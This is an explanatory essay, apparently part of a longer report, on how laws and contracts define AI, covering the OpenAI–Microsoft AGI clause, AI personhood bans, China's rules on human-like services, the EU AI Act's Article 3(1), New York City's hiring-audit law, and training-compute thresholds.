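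In 2000, three years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, the product in dispute is a chess program. A judge who follows current usage would probably leave the program out, given evidence like Hofstadter's remark that chess turned out not to require thought. A judge who follows 1950 usage would learn from Shannon that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, which points towards including it. But this judge has to separate what people meant in 1950 from what they believed. If "requiring intelligence" meant "impossible without intelligence", people could have used the phrase correctly and been wrong about chess. In that case the judge following 1950 usage could also leave the program out, because reading a statute by its original meaning doesn't rule out using later knowledge to apply it.

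In 2026 a chatbot drafts contracts and writes software. It seems clearly covered by the usage of 1950, since it does what Jefferson and Polanyi complained that chess machines could not do. Its coverage is less certain under current usage. The maker's lawyers could call experts to testify that drafting a contract turns out to need only the prediction of one word after another, just as chess turned out to need only calculation. If the court agreed, the clause would no longer cover the most capable machine it had ever applied to. People who worry about the AI effect therefore have a reason to prefer the American approach, at least for this clause. The ELIZA effect is another reason to prefer it, because a court that ignores current usage would also ignore a fashion for calling every friendly chatbot intelligent.

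The third step of the argument is therefore true of some laws in some countries. It holds only if the law uses an undefined word, or a definition that relies on one, and the court follows current usage.

### When the technology moves first

A fixed meaning does not help if the technology has changed so much that the old words no longer describe anything useful. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why legislators tend to end up in this position. While a technology is young, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what control it needs. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. One of his examples was the motor car. An early twentieth-century royal commission in Britain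 concluded that the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

Collingridge's dilemma applies to definitions as well as to controls. A legislator who defines AI early has to guess which features will matter, and may choose ones that turn out to be unimportant. One who waits can describe the dangerous machines much better, but by then companies have invested heavily in them and can lobby over the wording. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily reverse once they learn more. A definition is one of the easier things to reverse, if the legislature has arranged for someone to revise it.

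The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term *regulatory disconnection* for a mismatch that develops between law and technology. In *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution* (2008), he distinguishes two forms. A descriptive disconnection occurs when the words of a law no longer fit the technology. A normative disconnection occurs when the technology raises doubts about the value judgement behind the law, even if the words still fit.

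Cloning caused a descriptive disconnection in British law. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to make embryos without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. An anti-abortion group argued that such embryos fell outside the Act, leaving no law against cloning a baby, and in November 2001 a High Court judge agreed. Parliament passed an emergency ban within weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords held, in the case where Lord Bingham made his remark about dogs, that the Act had always covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos however they were made.

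In this case the statute's own definition caused the trouble. The ordinary meaning of "embryo" would have covered a cloned one, but the drafters had defined the word by the only method they knew of creating one. The courts solved the problem by looking past the definition's wording to its purpose, but this took over a year and left researchers unsure of the law in the meantime. A statute that defined AI by today's training methods would run the same risk, and its purpose might not be as clear as that of the 1990 Act.

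In "How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology" (2013), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that legislators often create these problems by making technology the target of regulation. Most harms that a new technology can cause are also possible without it, so its presence is rarely a sufficient reason for a rule, and a rule that names a technology is likely to become outdated. She thinks lawmakers should instead ask which existing laws need adjusting because people can now do new things. A law against unfairly refusing loans, for example, applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model made the decision, so nobody has to define AI.

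This is good advice for a large share of what people call AI regulation. It is less useful for monitored development, because oversight has to begin before anyone has been harmed, when there is only the model and the work going into it to examine. A law against breaking into computers already covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't require any regulator to examine the agents beforehand. A legislature that wants such early oversight has to name the technology somehow and accept that the name will need revising.

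### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft made important commercial rights depend on "AGI", a term with no settled meaning. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI therefore had a reason to find that AGI had arrived early, which Microsoft had a reason to dispute.

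OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This would be hard to enforce, since it doesn't say who does the comparing or how much work counts as "most". The companies behind a later agreement apparently saw this problem. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under this undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, published by The Decoder, says the agreement added this profit test to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

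A sum of money stays the same however people talk about intelligence, but this test was less precise than it looks. In the wording that Willison quotes, the systems only needed the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could still have argued over a forecast. The test also measures something other than what most people mean by AGI, since a company could build a machine that outperformed everyone at everything, give its services away and never meet the condition. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, which made an early declaration of AGI unlikely.

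Meanwhile, the term "AGI" was becoming less useful outside the contract. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed declaring one's own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, described relations between the two companies as so strained that OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust complaint while it waited for Microsoft to approve its conversion into a for-profit company.

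In October 2025 the companies tried a different solution. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) also reduced how much depended on the answer:

- Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
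- OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel verified AGI.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply to its models.

The panel made it harder for either company to decide the matter in its own favour, but it didn't supply a better definition. Experts would have disagreed about whether a system outperforms people at "most" valuable work, much as everyone else does, though a panel can settle a disagreement by voting. For the limits on Microsoft's own models, the companies instead used a quantity that an engineer can count.

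In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported this outright. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that no panel remained and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI.

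Just over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, who also said AGI had arrived, had named a definition or a test.

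Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman would have had to be more careful about saying "AGI", because a formal declaration would have triggered a review by the panel and put OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in question. By September he could use the word loosely because so little depended on it. The law didn't depend on it either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that the American government's review of the model was voluntary and that the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

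The contract had its own definition of AGI, so the clause's meaning did not change when Altman changed his mind about the term. The clause was a bad trigger because the two companies had opposite interests in a question that nobody knew how to settle. They solved this with dates and a cap on payments, which works well for dividing money. A safety law can't use that solution. If its duties began on a set date in 2030, they could come years after the first dangerous model, or burden companies before there was one.

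### Persons by decree

A legislature can also decide what a machine is for legal purposes and require courts to follow that decision. The European Parliament considered doing this for robots. Its resolution of February 2017 took up the idea of "electronic persons" from the 2016 draft report and asked the European Commission to examine it as a long-term option. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but did not bind the Commission.

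Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. Companies are legal persons, which is why they can own buildings and be sued. On this understanding, an electronic person would mainly be a way to pay compensation. Someone would set aside money or buy insurance for the robot, and an injured person could claim against it without having to prove which programmer was at fault.

In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and other fields objected in an open letter to the Commission that the proposal overrated what robots could do and drew too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood fits. A robot with the legal status of a human being would have human rights, such as a right to fair pay. If it instead had the status of a company, people would have to act for it, and the law might as well hold those people responsible directly. Other critics feared that manufacturers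 would use robot-persons with little money to shield themselves from claims. That objection seems the most serious, because manufacturers would have a strong incentive to do so. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Several American states have decided in advance to deny personhood to AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, so legislators were evidently worried about campaigns for the rights of nature as well as about AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", bar them from marrying, owning property and managing companies, and keep the people who build and use them responsible for any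 harm. Legislators in Missouri have considered a similar bill.

Such a decree almost completely blocks the argument from shifting meaning for the word "person". If most people in Utah came to regard their AI companions as persons, a Utah judge still could not do what the English judges did with "family", because the legislature has ruled it out. The change in attitude could affect the law only if voters elected legislators who repealed the decree. The decrees also suggest that legislators take the second step of the argument seriously, since there would be little point in forbidding judges to recognise robots as persons if nobody would ever ask them to.

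The law can give or withhold personhood, but it can't determine whether a machine is sentient. A court can still treat all machines as nonsentient, as the California court treated bees as fish. That legal fiction gives bees some protection, and nobody has to believe it. Under Ohio's declaration, if a machine one day did suffer, officials would have to act as though it didn't. The declaration could also clash with other laws. Many Americans favour a ban on developing sentient AI, but the ban might not apply to anything in a state that had declared every AI system nonsentient.

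### China's rules on human-like services

China has chosen to regulate interaction between people and machines. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published interim measures on AI services that interact in a human-like way, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists official aims that include healthy development of these services, national security and protecting individuals' rights. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent.

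The scope clause in the draft that the Cyberspace Administration put out for comment in December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that engage in emotional interaction with people through text, images, sound or video. An official can apply most of this without deciding whether the machine is intelligent or sentient. A companion chatbot like Replika would fall under the description even if everyone agreed that it had no mind. The duties in the draft also concerned the user. Providers would have to watch for signs of harmful use and intervene, and in some cases hand the conversation to a person when a user seemed at risk of self-harm. Article 10 of the final measures sets requirements for how providers design their services, according to Digital Policy Alert.

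The phrase "emotional interaction" in the scope clause makes the law's coverage depend partly on how people respond to a machine. Suppose a company sells an assistant for writing spreadsheets, and lonely users begin to confide in it. The program hasn't changed, but it now takes part in emotional conversations, so an official could reasonably ask whether the rules apply. This fits the argument from shifting meaning, because the way people treat a machine affects whether the law covers it. But a scope clause that depends on people's attitudes is defective only when the danger doesn't depend on them. Here it does, since the law is meant to protect people who become attached to machines, and its coverage should grow as attachment spreads.

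The company would still want to know whether the law covered its service. A provider can control how its chatbot talks but not whether users fall in love with it, so a duty triggered by users' feelings could surprise a careful company. A regulator could reduce this problem by judging the service mainly on its design and marketing, and treating users' behaviour as a reason to review that judgment.

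Rules like these may also influence the attitudes they respond to. If providers step in whenever a user seems too attached, fewer people may come to treat chatbots as friends or speak of them as having minds. No survey has measured this yet in China, where the measures have been in force for less than five months.

People become dependent on an AI companion by using it, so the drafters could wait to regulate a service until it reached the public. The December draft left out research and companies' internal use, so it would not have covered a frontier model running inside a laboratory. Chinese officials have other instruments for such models, including measures on ethical review that several regulators issued on 20 March 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour,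 emotions or health needs a further review by experts. The phrase "ethical risks" is very open-ended, so the committees will have to decide what it covers one project at a time.

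## How have laws defined an AI system, and what do the definitions catch and miss?

Most laws on AI first define "artificial intelligence" or "AI system" by describing the technology, and the rest of the law doesn't apply to a program outside that definition. Some definitions compare the machine with a human being, while others list technical traits, such as learning from data or producing predictions. China's rules on companion chatbots instead describe how a service interacts with its users.

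### Human abilities and technical traits

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Paul Weitzel (2025), examines 100 laws, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two don't define AI. Of the 68 that do, 36 describe it as imitating some human attribute, usually intelligence, and 31 refer to inference or reasoning. Definitions that compare AI with people are less likely than others to mention its outputs, so drafters seem to choose between describing how a machine thinks and describing what it does. Only fifteen of the texts are American, too few to show how US statutes usually define AI. MultiState's *What Is AI?* reports that state definitions vary widely, with some covering any simulation of human intelligence and others only software for particular decisions.

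Drafters often copy earlier definitions. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) traces nearly all the definitions in existing and proposed laws to four older ones. One of the four, in the American defence authorisation act for 2019, mixes the two approaches. Its five descriptions of AI include a system designed "to think or act like a human" and a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task. A program has to fit only one of the five, so the definition is as broad as all of them together.

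Weitzel thinks definitions that compare AI with people cover weak machines that seem human and miss powerful ones that don't. The script for the chatbot ELIZA fitted on a page and a half, and the program ran on a computer with less processing power than a modern sprinkler system. A law on machines that seem human would cover ELIZA, but might not cover a program that controls a power grid and never talks to anyone.

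A definition that compares AI with people also needs a date. The AGI test in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", doesn't give one. Weitzel points out that by 1901 machines had taken over most of the work that was valuable in 1700. The steel plough alone cut the time needed to turn a field from 96 hours to eight. This mechanization wasn't AGI, partly because a plough isn't autonomous, but it shows that "most work" could mean work as it is today or as it is in whatever year a court hears the case.

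The AI effect is another problem for these definitions. As evidence for it, Weitzel cites an experiment in which participants read about either trees or recent advances in AI, then rated how essential attributes from calculating to loving are to being human. The experiment measured what people consider distinctively human, which isn't quite the same as what they think takes intelligence. It still matters for a law that defines AI as software with "human-like" abilities, because a reader who no longer thinks of calculation as especially human may no longer think the law covers it.

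Technical definitions depend less on attitudes, but they can be very broad. By Weitzel's count, a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions under which a sundial would count as AI, because it takes the angle of the sun as an input and turns it into a new statement about the world, the time of day. A mercury thermometer does something similar with heat. No regulator is going to inspect sundials, but nobody can tell from a definition that covers them which machines the legislature was worried about.

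### How the European Union arrived at its definition

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs for "human-defined objectives". The annex listed machine learning, approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. A developer could check a program against the list fairly easily. But the list covered a great deal of ordinary statistics, and according to Schuett some people wrongly concluded that the law would regulate any use of Bayesian statistics. He called the term AI in the draft an "empty shell", because the list of techniques and a second list of high-risk uses determined what the law would regulate.

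The rest of the draft's wording resembled the OECD's 2019 definition, which covered a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (Route Fifty, 2023).

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition. It added "content" to the outputs, which made clear that the definition included chatbots and image generators. It also required a system to *infer* how to generate its outputs, and replaced "human-defined objectives" with objectives that may be "explicit or implicit".

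Weitzel considers the old phrase about objectives a serious mistake. If AI means a machine that pursues goals people gave it, a machine that has begun to pursue other goals is no longer AI, and the law stops applying when people most need it. He thinks the new phrase has the same fault, because he takes an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective implies. The Commission reads the phrase more broadly, saying that people may deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour and that such objectives can arise from training data or from the system's contact with its environment. Courts don't have to accept this reading, but they probably should, because otherwise the law could fail to cover a machine that pursues goals its makers didn't give it.

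The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the annex of techniques and used most of the OECD's new wording in Article 3(1). The annex's techniques now appear only in recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, which includes machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but omits the statistical methods.

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and four days later the European Commission approved draft guidelines on how to read it. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's original proposal for those amendments included no change to the definition in Article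 3(1).

### Applying Article 3(1) to four programs

The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements. Four familiar programs show how much each element excludes:

- A *spreadsheet* calculates with formulas that its user types in.
- A *logistic regression* estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower's failure to repay a loan.
- A *classical chess program* searches through possible moves by rules that a programmer wrote.
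- A *large language model* generates text after training on vast amounts of it.

| Element of Article 3(1) | Spreadsheet | Logistic regression | Classical chess program | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after release (optional) | No | Usually no | No | Usually no |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Doubtful | Yes, to match past cases | Yes, to win | Yes, to predict text, among others |
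| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Sometimes | Predictions | Decisions | Content |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Commission's view | Outside | Apparently outside | Apparently outside | Inside |

Most elements of the definition exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any computer, and the Commission extends it to biological systems that provide computing capacity, presumably meaning computers grown from living cells.

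The Commission chose a weak meaning of "autonomy". A program has enough autonomy if it produces an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person supplied all the inputs. Requiring decisions to originate in the machine would have been more demanding. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt after release. The element about outputs excludes almost nothing, because the Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions only as examples.

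The definition therefore depends almost entirely on inference. According to recital 12, inference separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and from systems that only carry out rules written by people. To decide whether a system infers, the Commission looks mainly at whether developers built it with techniques that derive a model from data or draw conclusions from encoded knowledge.

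Weitzel thinks this distinction fails. The recital describes inference as something beyond "basic data processing". But Turing showed in 1936 that a very simple machine, which only reads and changes symbols on a paper tape, can in principle carry out any computation a computer can. A language model is therefore basic data processing repeated an enormous number of times. Turing's proof does show that no single step marks a program as AI, but programs built from the same steps can still differ from one another. A lawyer could still distinguish programs whose rules a person wrote from programs whose rules a computer worked out from examples.

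That distinction makes spreadsheets and language models easy to classify. A spreadsheet adds up a column because someone typed the formula, and the Commission excludes standard spreadsheet software from the definition unless it includes AI features. The Commission uses language models as an example of learning from data, so the definition covers them.

The logistic regression is much harder. Suppose a bank scores each applicant by starting at −2 and adding 0.5 for every missed payment. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of default. An applicant with no missed payments has a score of −2 and a probability of about 12 percent, while one with four has a score of 0 and a probability of 50 percent. A computer, rather than a person at the bank, set the −2 and 0.5 by finding the values that best matched thousands of past loans.

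This is learning from labelled examples, which the Commission calls *supervised learning* and lists as an AI technique. A few pages later, the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among the well-established methods that can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The passage is badly written. A bank's lawyers would probably argue that it applies to a credit score, but a court could decide that it doesn't, because it is mainly about programs that speed up other calculations, such as weather simulations.

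They could also rely on the Commission's suggestion that a method's long use may indicate that it is only basic data processing. This comes close to making the AI effect official. Banks have used logistic regression for decades, but nobody has shown that familiar methods treat applicants more fairly than new ones, and language models will one day be familiar too. The guidelines also exclude some programs because they adjust themselves only to run more efficiently, and not "in an intelligent way", although Article 3(1) mentions intelligence only in the name of the technology.

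The Commission treats the classical chess program as an example of software outside the definition because it can assess positions without first learning from data. Such a program looks several moves ahead, assuming that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. It scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula, in which a queen might be worth nine pawns, and picks the move with the best guaranteed score.

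However, early medical expert systems didn't learn from data either. Programmers wrote down what doctors knew, and the systems drew conclusions from it. The Commission counts these systems as AI and lists searching among the operations they may use. Older chess programs also search and rely on knowledge that experts have put into rules. It is difficult to see why the Commission counts a program built on doctors' knowledge as AI but not one built on grandmasters' knowledge. The 2021 draft would have covered both, since its annex included search methods. The Commission's account does cover newer chess programs such as AlphaZero, which learned to play well through machine learning. Two chess programs could therefore have a different legal status even if their buyers noticed no difference between them.

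The Act places no duties on a chess program, whether or not it counts as an AI system. The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Most duties depend on a second test, such as whether the system is for recruitment, credit scoring or estimating whether an offender will reoffend. Weitzel complains that Article 3(1) covers Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft. He is probably right about Word, which predicts the end of a sentence with a statistical model, but recital 12 may exclude Minecraft, which mostly follows rules that its programmers wrote. Even if both are AI systems, neither has a high-risk use, so the complaint is less worrying than it sounds.

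When a law defines AI and then regulates only a list of high-risk uses, a definition that is too narrow is worse than one that is too broad, because the list can exempt harmless programs but can't bring back ones the definition excluded. If a court accepted that logistic regression is not AI, a bank could use it to refuse loans without following the rules for high-risk uses, even though credit scoring is on the list. A bank that used a neural network for the same decisions would have to comply. Drafters of such laws should therefore define AI broadly and use the list to narrow what is regulated.

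### Schuett's test for definitions

Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term AI to set a law's scope. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law and from good drafting practice. The definition should cover neither too much nor too little. It should be precise and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should be easy to apply using only information that people usually have, and it should still work as technology advances.

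He judges that existing definitions of AI include too much, leave out too much, and are imprecise. He thinks it debatable whether they are understandable and practicable, and points out that a court couldn't hold a Turing test every time it had to classify a product. Flexibility is the only requirement he thinks they meet. He assessed the 2021 draft and older definitions, not the final Article 3(1), but the trouble with logistic regression and chess suggests that the final wording is no more precise than the draft, which at least gave developers a list of techniques to check.

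Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is an extreme case, in reply to the objection that courts cope with vague words all the time. He adds that if judges had to define the term case by case, their definition would need to meet the same requirements. That is true, but judges have an advantage over legislators because they can look at the actual system first.

Schuett proposes defining the sources of risk instead. These may be a technical approach (how developers build the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). A virtual assistant that reminds its owner of birthdays and one that can spend its owner's money may use the same technology, but only the second may call for consumer protection. Schuett rates all three kinds of definition as precise and understandable. He thinks only definitions based on applications avoid covering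 too much, and that each of the three kinds covers too little when used alone.

He therefore recommends combining them, and gives the example of a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". This makes the law narrower, but it can only make the second problem worse, because a system now has to meet every condition. If a police supplier trained its software with a different method, the law wouldn't cover that software, even if it misidentified just as many innocent people. The technical condition adds very little besides this loophole, so the law would be better without it, unless the law was meant to address a fault peculiar to supervised learning.

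### Where a model ends and a system begins

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI *system*, but developers may change only the model inside it, or only the software around the model. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic papers and official documents, and 43 for "AI model". The Act has separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, but it never defines the term "AI model" on its own.

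Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters plus architecture, which makes some cases fairly clear. Suppose a hospital supplier buys a language model and turns it into a tool that sorts patients by urgency. If the supplier adds a filter and written instructions, it has changed the system but not the model. If it continues training the model on hospital records, it has changed the parameters, and so the model. Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer attaches a small set of extra trained parameters to an otherwise unchanged model, because the addition is trained, like a model, but the customer can remove it as easily as a filter.

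Companies also have reasons to dispute what counts as part of a model. Clearview AI trained facial recognition software on up to three billion images. When regulators said that it violated people's privacy, the company answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to privacy law, so a better definition of "model" might not have changed them, though it would have made Clearview's argument easier to assess.

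Where a system ends is as unclear as the line between system and model. Weitzel notes that modern software constantly relies on libraries and online services that other people maintain. If a high-risk recruitment tool sends applications to an outside translation service, that service may be part of the high-risk system. He worries that duties could spread from program to program this way. The hospital supplier can at least list the components it relies on, and a regulator could require that list without deciding where the system ends.

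### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows what can happen when a definition depends on facts that only the regulated company knows. The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

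The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The technical half of the law's definition is very broad. It covers "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling" and similar methods, according to CIO Dive, and would include the logistic regression that the EU's guidelines seem to exclude. The other half requires that the tool be used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's final rule, a tool meets this requirement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

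An employer whose recruiters see a score beside each CV can say that the score is just one consideration among several, in which case the law doesn't apply. Neither an applicant nor a researcher looking at the company's website can check this. Even the recruiters may not know how much the score influenced them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may have been breaking the law, but some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so the absence of an audit doesn't prove a violation. The paper calls this "null compliance".

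Later research found much the same. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not clearly defined either the tools or an independent auditor. The companies that sold, audited and used the tools had therefore decided for themselves what the law meant in practice.

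In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement, which he judged "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. A newsletter from the comptroller, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post their audits. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

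If those figures are right, the city was not looking hard enough, since the state's auditors applied the same law to the same companies and found far more than the city did. The definition also made the city's job harder, because an employer that considered itself exempt had no duty to tell anyone or explain why. A better law could require every employer that uses scoring software, including those that claim an exemption, to file a short statement of how recruiters use the scores, which the city could then check. Employers could still lie, but the city could punish a false statement more easily than a missing web page.

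### Regulating harmful uses without defining AI

Some lawyers would avoid these problems by leaving AI undefined and regulating what people do with it. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, whom Schuett quotes, say we don't need to decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot: "What we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior." Some American states have moved toward this approach. MultiState reports that their legislators avoid the term "AI" and write about "automated decision making" so that they can target specific harms.

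This approach is better for many harms, as Bennett Moses's advice to legislators also implies. In cases like credit scoring, it also leaves banks no reason to choose an older method just to escape the law, because the same rule applies whatever software they use.

Local Law 144 shows the difficulty with relying on such rules alone. New York employers were already forbidden to discriminate by race or sex. The city added the audits because rejected candidates usually can't see how a tool treated everyone else, and so can't prove discrimination. A law that requires employers to check for bias has to specify which tools to check. Phrases like "automated decision making" are still definitions, and employers can dispute what they cover. The city's definition also depended heavily on how a tool was used, and employers could most easily interpret that part in their own favour.

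Weitzel suggests deciding for each field whether to risk a definition that is too broad or one that is too narrow. For autonomous weapons he would accept one that is too broad, because a developer that evaded a narrow definition could release something lethal. For telemarketing he would prefer a specific, narrow definition, because a few unwanted calls matter less than imposing extra costs on every developer of a mobile app. This approach is sensible, and it explains why a single definition of AI for a whole legal system is probably a bad idea. But it requires legislators to know roughly how bad the worst outcome in a field could be, and they disagree about that for the most advanced models.

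Rules about use are weakest for models still under development, because a model can do harm in a test before any customer uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use that a legislator could list. The drafters of the AI Act ran into this problem and gave general-purpose models their own chapter, in which the strictest duties depend largely on how much computing power was used to train them.

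## Can an amount of computing power stand in for a definition?

A model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, does not depend on how anyone defines "intelligence". Most laws on the most advanced models now use a compute threshold, often 10^26 operations, to determine when their rules apply.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them in more ways and more people rely on them. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies. Cloud providers can also check the amount used from their own records without learning how the model works. For monitored development, the most important advantage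 is that developers can estimate the amount before training begins, when there is no model to test.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the compute of pre-training with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations in the training run, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four operations per parameter. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

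Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Austria's regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is almost four times the EU's limit of 10^25 but 38 percent of the 10^26 limit that American legislators have preferred.

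An overseer who knew neither N nor D could estimate the number of operations from the hardware instead. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Llama's training would have taken about 200,000 chip-weeks at that rate, for example 20,000 chips running for ten weeks. Real runs take longer because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

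A FLOP in these laws is a single floating-point operation, so the limit is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has driven. FLOP per second measures how fast a computer works, like the car's speed. Digital Magazin notes that even official documents confuse the two.

### The limits so far

| Rule | Status | Training compute | Test of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Above 10^26 | None |
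| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 | Compute for training had to cost at least $100 million (added later) |
| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties from $500 million in annual revenue |
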